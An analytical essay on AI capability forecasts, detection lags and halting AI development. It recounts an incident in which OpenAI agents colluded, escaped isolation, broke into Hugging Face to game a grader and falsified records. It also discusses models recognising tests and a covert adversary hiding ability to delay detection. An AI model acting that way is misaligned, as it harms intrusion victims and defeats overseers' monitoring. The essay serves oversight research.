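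### Real work

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives success rates by the time a person would need, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. The last two rows below are rough estimates, which come from fitting a curve like METR's to the first two:

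| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task completed half the time | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the agents' horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the horizon was only about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured. At 80% success, it hardly grew, though this estimate lies far outside the range of the data.

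Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also contrasts test scores with real work. He estimates from test scores that the best models in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. He concludes that the popular charts badly mislead people about present ability and future growth.

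His comparison probably overstates the gap. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which holds down the success rate, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Still, the agents' strengths are clearly uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. They are also weak at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

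A model that is too unreliable to run a research project may still be dangerous. Breaking into a computer has a clear result, and an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 60 independent attempts will succeed 95% of the time. AI's ability to escape control may therefore follow the test scores more closely than its usefulness at work does.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

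How fast AI gains on humans depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. This ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be.

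METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this guess.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers an alternative to METR's explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so they may have benefited from the same technique later. This explains the public scores about as well as METR's account does, but METR also saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

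According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

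The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have had newer results in mind, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. Google's October finding shows that a company can automate much of its coding without progressing noticeably faster, perhaps because other work slows it down.

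### Growing dependence

The window could also close without any jump in capability, if people came to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, September 2026) contains early signs of this reliance. Before June, the company's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Fewer researchers came to the sessions where colleagues helped with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Staff who no longer do such work will find it harder to take over if the company has to stop its agents.

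OpenAI could still stop some of them. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power devoted to Astra fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the company controlled the model it was worried about without much reducing its training as a whole.

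Suppose that shutting down existing AI systems would reduce a country's output by 1% today, that this loss doubles every year as firms replace staff with AI, and that no government would accept a loss above 10%. After a little over three years, no government would accept a shutdown, even if no better model had appeared. Governments could still accept a halt to new training, because existing systems would keep working. Dependence on AI is therefore a particular problem for people who want to stop late, since a late halt may have to include systems already in use.

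Governments may also decide too slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that people do not think faster and institutions do not meet faster when technology speeds up. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would be much as if people were awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but Kennedy's advisers needed several days to agree on the quarantine.

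For now, governments have considerable power over AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the American government could require companies to pace AI development today with almost no preparation. For example, it could order them to use all their computing power to serve customers rather than to train models. Such an order would constrain only American companies, and the government would have to be willing to issue it.

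### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have made errors in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

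The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her first forecast and far below her second. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had made its tasks harder by then and companies may have stronger unreleased models. But she seems to have reacted too strongly to one noisy result, the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

AI progress in 2025 was slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For example, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when it reached about $20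 billion.

The group's later forecasts moved the other way:

- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made little change and said they felt somewhat more confident.
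- **November 2026.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. The forecasters calculated from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. Either the model was overconfident or METR's guess about the cause of the speed-up was wrong.

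These experts changed their dates by a year or more within a few months. In November their methods drew on much of the same evidence but still gave median dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Nobody can check the dates yet because the milestones have not arrived. The record gives little reason to trust any forecast of the point of no return to within a year, and it doesn't reliably show whether forecasters expect AI too early or too late.

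### How feedback widens the range of dates

Recursive self-improvement makes the dates harder to forecast because small differences in its strength grow over time. Suppose that capability now doubles in 3.6 months, and that each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the same time, or 20% more. The time to the point of no return then depends on how many doublings away it is:

| Each doubling takes | Five doublings away | Ten doublings away |
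|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 12 months | 16 months |
| The same time | 18 months | 36 months |
| 20% more time than the last | 27 months | 93 months |

The fastest and slowest cases differ by about 15 months if five doublings remain, and by more than six years if ten remain. In the fastest case, capability would reach any level within 18 months. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but people might lose control before it reached that limit.

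In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR study strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. People often combine the two claims, but progress will keep accelerating only if better AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour produces more research, and that research improves AI enough to continue the cycle.

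Davidson sees the clearest evidence for the first of these steps. The second could still fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks people couldn't handle.

Bottlenecks would narrow the range of possible dates by ruling out the earliest. If people still had to do a quarter of the research, even infinitely fast AI could only quadruple the pace. Computing power is another possible limit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If chips became the main constraint, outsiders could forecast AI progress partly from chip production.

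That does not seem to have happened yet. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

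### What each pattern would favour

If capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, triggers become more attractive, because people could forecast roughly when a model will reach a given level and start a halt early enough to allow for the lags. A late stop would also be safer, provided people knew what level was dangerous and had not become so dependent on AI that they could not act. If real-world power trails far behind test scores, people have more time to adapt, and the case for an immediate halt is weaker.

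Wide uncertainty about when AI will overtake humans favours an earlier stop, because the best date depends heavily on the chance that this happens unexpectedly early. The present evidence is closer to wide uncertainty than to narrow. METR's doubling time is fairly stable, but nobody knows how many doublings remain, whether they will get shorter, or how closely AI's power follows its test scores.

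The most direct way to tell the patterns apart is to check whether each doubling on the same kind of task takes less time than the last, but the difference is slow to appear. In the example above, the first two doublings take 6.5 months if progress is speeding up and 7.9 months if it is slowing down. That gap is hard to detect when the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone covered more than three and a half doublings. After four doublings the difference is obvious, at 11 months against 19, but if the point of no return was five doublings away, only one is left.

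Other observations could help identify the cause sooner. If Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from adopting reinforcement learning late, its progress should stay at the new rate. If AI research agents caused it, progress should accelerate again as the agents improve, even without a new training method or faster growth in computing power. A similar acceleration at Google DeepMind would make a cause specific to Anthropic less likely.

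In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed still needed at least one human intervention. If that share fell sharply and METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations useful, this would suggest that difficulty with open-ended work, one of the main remaining bottlenecks, was disappearing.

None of these observations measures whether people can still stop the systems. Companies could test that directly by switching off their research agents for a week and recording which work their staff could no longer do.

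## How late humans notice a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability can lead to a halt only after someone who can order one recognises it. Earlier examples used an assumed total lag of nine months, with no estimate of how long detection takes. People may notice late because tests fail to reveal what a model can do, companies use models before outsiders see them, or models behave differently when tested. People may also see a warning and disagree about what it means.

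### Why recognition comes late

A model may have an ability for months before any test reveals it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI in five applied fields, points out that models often fail when given a bare question but succeed with tools and better instructions. A failed test therefore shows only that the model couldn't do the task when tested that way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server can stop a model that has the ability. Researchers can clear these obstacles by hand, but only for a small number of tasks.

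Some abilities appear only when AI agents work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents collaborated without permission. They reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run, so testing agents one at a time would have missed what they could do as a group.

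Most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. Rules that require tests before release don't cover such a model, and companies tend to use internal models with fewer safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, later experiments found that similar misconduct could be over 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A test under those conditions would have shown very little of what the model did in the laboratory.

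Even for models that companies release, outsiders often can't tell how long independent testers had access. Developers disclosed no testing period for many models, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation by miclchen.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises research that found leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Changing a model's internal representation of being tested also changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

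Models seldom mention such suspicions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) checked the written reasoning of 15 models under four conditions. For 11 of them, the share of reasoning that treated the exchange as a test stayed below 5% in every condition. The average was 2.7% when a cue was in the user's message and 0.9% when it was in a tool's output. These figures probably underestimate how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without writing it down, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns.

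It is unclear how much this awareness distorts results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which stated awareness had little effect on test behaviour, and another in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Training may be increasing this awareness. In one family of open models, extending the final stage of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the models mentioned being tested.

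Finally, people can disagree about the same evidence. Using an AI classifier, METR counted at least 20% of agents as showing an interest in falsifying their own records. Earlier counts with looser criteria had given about 50%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that evidence that a system can do something is little help in predicting whether it will try, and that gaps in testing do not prove that the tests missed a dangerous ability. A cautious official and a confident developer could both accept these points and still disagree about whether to stop.

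### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left each other messages in a shared internal software store, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic grader. According to METR, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

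METR studied the agents' conduct but did not assess how OpenAI detected it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, its summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the messages' significance |
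| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call staff | Agents scanning the internal network during a test | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents with administrator control of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | Hugging Face closed the flaws and told the public |
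| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security monitoring and responders | Unusual use of credentials, then a link to the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The detection lag was about eight weeks if we count from the late May sighting, or ten from the first known message between agents on 12 May. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows by about 40% in eight weeks. The response was much faster than the detection. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

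That lag is short compared with the nine months in the earlier examples, but this case was probably easy to detect. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and their activity was heavy enough to make the software store fail. Where METR saw them reason about falsifying records, the goal was to deceive the automatic grader, not people. Even so, the victim discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

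OpenAI already had several warnings, so more tests would not necessarily have helped. Different people saw the warnings at different times, and those with the authority to act did not understand how they were connected. In June, the on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents' messages but judged that it could continue. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

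Understanding the incident afterwards also took weeks. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. The model made mistakes that they missed for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on it. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

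METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Hugging Face used AI to spot a break-in and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. Safeguards that limit misuse can therefore lengthen the detection lag if nobody arranges access for defenders in advance.

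OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and testing as well as ordinary internal use. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule requires less evidence for a pause than staff relied on in June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

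OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Fewer false alarms mean longer delays

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in a field called change detection, where the aim is to notice quickly when the source of a stream of noisy measurements changes. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

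A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. After each test, the observer estimates how many times more likely the result would be if the dangerous capability were present than if it were absent, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total. Results that point to danger raise the total, and reassuring results lower it, though never below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level. Several weak warnings can therefore add up to an alarm, which did not happen at OpenAI in May and June.

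In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden found how fast any such method can be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that no method has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so Lorden looked for the shortest delay in the worst case. It is approximately

delay = ln(γ)/I

where γ is the average time between false alarms and I is the average information that each observation gives after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why. To keep false alarms as rare as γ requires, the observer has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence, and each observation supplies I units.

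Suppose evaluators test a model every month, accept one false alarm in 120 months, and learn 0.8 units from each test. The shortest delay is then ln(120)/0.8, or about 6 months. If the model conceals enough to halve I, the delay doubles to about 12 months. With a response lag of 3 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger has to fall from about 18% to about 6% of the no-return level. The table gives the delay for other rates of false alarm, with the trigger level in brackets:

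| Average time between false alarms | Without concealment (I = 0.8) | With concealment (I = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months (31%) | 6 months (17%) |
| 10 years | 6 months (18%) | 12 months (6%) |
| 100 years | 9 months (10%) | 18 months (2%) |

Accepting one false alarm a year instead of one every ten years would almost make up for the concealment. If each false alarm led to a one-month halt, people would lose about a twelfth of their development time. That is a large loss, but it may be better than setting the trigger at 6%, which current systems might already have passed.

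A model could halve I, and so double the delay, by hiding only 29% of the rise in its average test score. This figure assumes that scores are normally distributed, so that I grows with the square of the change in the average. Under the same assumption, an I of 0.8 corresponds to a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations.

More frequent testing helps if each test provides new evidence. If weekly tests are each as informative as the monthly ones, the delay falls from 6 months to about 8 weeks. Asking the same model the same questions every week would help much less, because the results would mostly repeat. Watching what models do in their ordinary work could provide far more evidence. That is a good reason for OpenAI's new monitoring, but only while models' written reasoning remains honest.

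Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit as false alarms become very rare, so these delays are approximate. It also assumes that the change happens all at once and that the observer knows what the measurements look like before and after it. AI capability grows gradually, and nobody has data from a system beyond the point of no return, so real delays will probably be longer.

Detection delays could be much longer if the system knows how people are watching it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an opponent that knows how many false alarms the observer will accept. By changing its behaviour only slightly, the opponent can make the delay grow in proportion to γ, the average time between false alarms, instead of ln(γ). If false alarms came once in ten years, detection might take years too. An opponent that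 hides this way has to limit what it does, and therefore the harm it causes. But an AI system could hide an ability by not using it until people could no longer respond.

### Attacking on suspicion

States face the same problem when a rival may be arming in secret. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled it in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state chooses whether to invest in weapons that would shift power, whereas in Goldstein's two-round example power shifts by itself. The state's rival may or may not see the investment.

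If a state's rival would certainly see it arming, the two sides stay at peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state. If the state could arm unseen, it may be tempted to do so and reveal the new weapons only once it has them. The rival knows this, so it may attack without proof that the state is arming.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strongly the value of arming depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a state spends 2 on arming, gains 10 if it succeeds, and loses 30 if it is attacked. Its rival sees a secret programme with probability s and always attacks if it does. If the rival never attacks without seeing a programme, arming is worth 10(1 − s) − 2 − 30s, or 8 − 40s.

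- **Detection is 25% likely.** Arming is worth −2, so the state doesn't arm and the rival has no reason to attack.
- **Detection is 10% likely.** Arming is worth 4, so the rival can't take the lack of evidence as proof that the state is harmless. Suppose a war would cost the rival 20, and facing an armed state would cost it 100. It then has reason to attack if it thinks a hidden programme is more than 20% likely.

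In the second case, neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the state always armed, the rival would always attack, but if the rival always attacked, the state would gain nothing by arming. In the stable outcome, the state arms about 22% of the time, and the rival attacks two thirds of the time when it has seen nothing. Four in five of these attacks hit a state that is not arming.

Such mistakes are more common when the attacker loses less from a war. If the rival would lose only 5, it would attack on a suspicion of 5%, and 19 out of 20 such attacks would hit a harmless target. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion, that a more effective preventive war is more likely to hit a state that isn't arming. A state seldom dares to arm if it expects its rival to attack effectively and with little loss, so the remaining suspicions are mostly wrong.

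### Iraq in 2003

Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Outsiders had missed the scale of Iraq's earlier secret programme, so a failure to find weapons did little to reassure American leaders. There were also no inspectors in Iraq from the end of 1998 until November 2002.

The available evidence was ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium, while experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets. An American intelligence estimate in October 2002 nevertheless concluded that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

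On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion of Iraq began about two weeks later. American investigators afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

Debs and Monteiro's model explains how a powerful state could rationally attack a much weaker one on evidence like this. The United States expected a fairly easy war and greatly feared what might happen if it waited. But that expectation was badly wrong, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. Many critics think American leaders had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein, or had made up their minds before they looked at the evidence. If so, the suspicion of hidden arming explains less of the decision, and better information might not have prevented the war.

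### Halting AI on ambiguous evidence

The model implies that people who halt AI on ambiguous evidence should expect to be wrong most of the time. That error rate would be intolerable if the response were war, but an earlier example showed that a six-month halt can be worthwhile even if the alarm is almost always false.

Pausing training can also resolve the doubt that prompted the pause, because researchers can keep examining a model after they stop improving it. The invasion of Iraq, by contrast, cut short inspections that were beginning to show whether the country had weapons of mass destruction. Ambiguous evidence is therefore a much better reason to pause one's own training than to attack somebody else's data centre. But if a rival country refuses to stop, its hidden training could create the situation that Debs and Monteiro describe, in which each government can imagine the worst about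 the other's laboratories.

Deterrence works less well against AI systems than against states. In the model, a state chooses whether to arm, and fear of an attack can dissuade it. An AI system becomes more capable mostly because developers train it, so the threat of a halt can influence the developers but can't make the system less capable.

### What transparency would change

Transparency between countries could make a lack of evidence more meaningful. In the worked example, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 25% removed both the secret arming and the attacks based on suspicion. Inspectors would only have to find enough hidden projects to make hiding one a bad gamble, as long as governments believed that discovery would have serious consequences.

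Transparency could also shorten the detection lag by making each observation more informative. If outside access and shared records doubled I from 0.8 to 1.6, the delay in the monthly example would fall from 6 months to 3, and the trigger could rise from 18% to about 32% of the no-return level. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones. OpenAI's June responders might have learned from a shared log that another team had seen similar behaviour in May.

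A company that voluntarily discloses an incident may suffer for it while a secretive rival does not. During its investigation, METR worried that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce this pressure because companies could not avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

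Some details of safety tests are better kept private. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they recognised a test. Publishing exact test designs could have a similar effect if developers later train models on them, so companies could give those designs to inspectors and publish only the results and incidents.

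Even with full access, outsiders may not be able to rule out a dangerous capability. Iraq had let inspectors back in by 2003, but it could not prove that it had no hidden weapons programme. Similarly, a developer that opens its records to outsiders can show what its models have done and how they scored on tests, but it can't yet show that they lack an ability that no test has brought out.

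## How long a halt takes, whether it holds and what the time buys

After people recognise a danger, they have to decide on a halt, find the legal power to order it, get competing companies to stop together and check that they have stopped. A single company can act quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped working with a family of models about four days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Only a government can stop every company in its country, and governments take much longer.

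### From decision to effect

By early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three serious bills on the most capable AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

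Congress would have to pass the bill first. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to an announcement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In Van Evera's terms, this is a power to preempt. Officials who wanted a preventive halt would probably need the bill's other powers.

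Lifland and colleagues think the American government could order companies to pace AI under existing law. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog disputes this because nobody has used the relevant laws to slow a technology down, and one of them, the Defense Production Act, is meant to make factories produce more in wartime. The commenter expects an ordinary federal rule to take 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge could suspend or cancel it. A blog comment carries little authority, and agencies can sometimes skip the usual procedure in an emergency, but the lack of precedent makes the legal doubt real.

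| Way of stopping | Response lag | Growth in capability meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops its own work | About 4 days | 3% |
| SAFE AI Act, once passed | 18 months | 32-fold |
| Ordinary federal rule | 12 to 24 months | 10-fold to 100-fold |

Officials can move faster when companies cooperate. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In early December the White House's SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. But informal pressure is less dependable when a company has a lot to lose by complying.

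A new law could lengthen the response lag. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

Competing companies also need to know that the others have stopped. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Sorting is difficult because some safety research also improves capability, and companies can use conversations with customers as training data. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capability research. If companies built this system voluntarily, a later law could rely on it, which would shorten the response lag.

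### How much delay each measure brings

Even a measure that takes effect immediately may gain little time. The AI Futures Project expects far more delay from a cap on research than from the waiting period and the six-week training pause described earlier:

| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on capability research | The cap starts in January 2027 | About a year until rapid recursive self-improvement |
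| A new model may not help build later ones for 60 to 90 days | The wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| One company pauses one pretraining run for six weeks | The rest of its research continues | 2 or 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

All three estimates come from one group's modelling. Lifland calls the assumptions about the waiting period generous, and Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. The ranking is more believable than the figures. A pause in one training run barely slows progress because researchers keep improving algorithms and data in the meantime. A waiting period keeps AI research reliant on models two or three months old, so at first it delays progress by roughly that much. For as long as it lasts, the cap reduces the experiments, training and AI labour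 that produce progress.

A cap also gains more time if it starts earlier. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, so a 15% cap would cut that research to less than a quarter of its previous level. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research group Forethought, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more computing power speeds up the period of rapid self-improvement about fivefold. By the same rule, the cap would slow progress by a factor of (64/15)^0.7, or about 2.8.

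- If rapid self-improvement was seven months away, it would now take about 19 months, a delay of a year.
- If it was two months away, it would take about five and a half months, a delay of three and a half.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model in which progress also depends heavily on computing power: if computing power grows half as fast, so does the task time horizon. In two families of open AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, as the model predicts. If this also holds for current AI models, halving the growth in computing power would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months. With a total lag of 18 months, people could then set the trigger at 18% of the no-return level instead of 3%. But the AI models tested were much weaker than today's,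 and reinforcement learning has since become more important.

Some supporters of slower progress think a complete pause is the wrong tool. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the levels of capability where they need it. The essay recommends adjustable limits on computing power for AI research and a tax on deploying the most capable models. In the example above, a cap stretches seven months of dangerous progress to 19, while a one-year halt that ends before the dangerous period leaves it at seven. This is a good argument for slowing progress near the dangerous levels, but auditors would have to enforce the limits throughout that period, when companies would have the most to gain by cheating.

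Lifland and colleagues would combine both approaches. They would start with a temporary pause because it is simple to order. Companies could later resume training under one of two limits. One would require them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, whose code and results they would publish. The other would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Eventually outside assessors would enforce a limit on risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. This monthly limit adds up to about 11% a year and is ten times the hazard rate at which people should stop if a catastrophe would lose 1,000 months of benefit.

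### What wears a halt down

Progress in algorithms weakens any halt that works by controlling chips, which is why Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well. Carlsmith notes that such research is harder to monitor than chips. Suppose a hidden project has a hundredth of the computing power used in today's leading training runs. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates, the project could match those runs in about 3.7 years. If a ban on research cut the pace of improvement to a third, matching them would take about 11 years.

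A halt could slow this progress even without a research ban, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to the idea that better algorithms alone could drive runaway progress. But the essay concludes that a shortage of computing power would probably not prevent runaway progress until its late stages. If that is right, limiting chips alone would not slow progress much.

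Chinese companies can catch up by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and may steal algorithms or whole models. Lifland and colleagues point out that slowing American companies would therefore also slow Chinese ones, by leaving them less to copy or steal. This probably holds only until the Chinese companies have nearly caught up, after which their progress depends on their own research and an American halt no longer restrains them. Lifland thinks the American lead is much shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety requires, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

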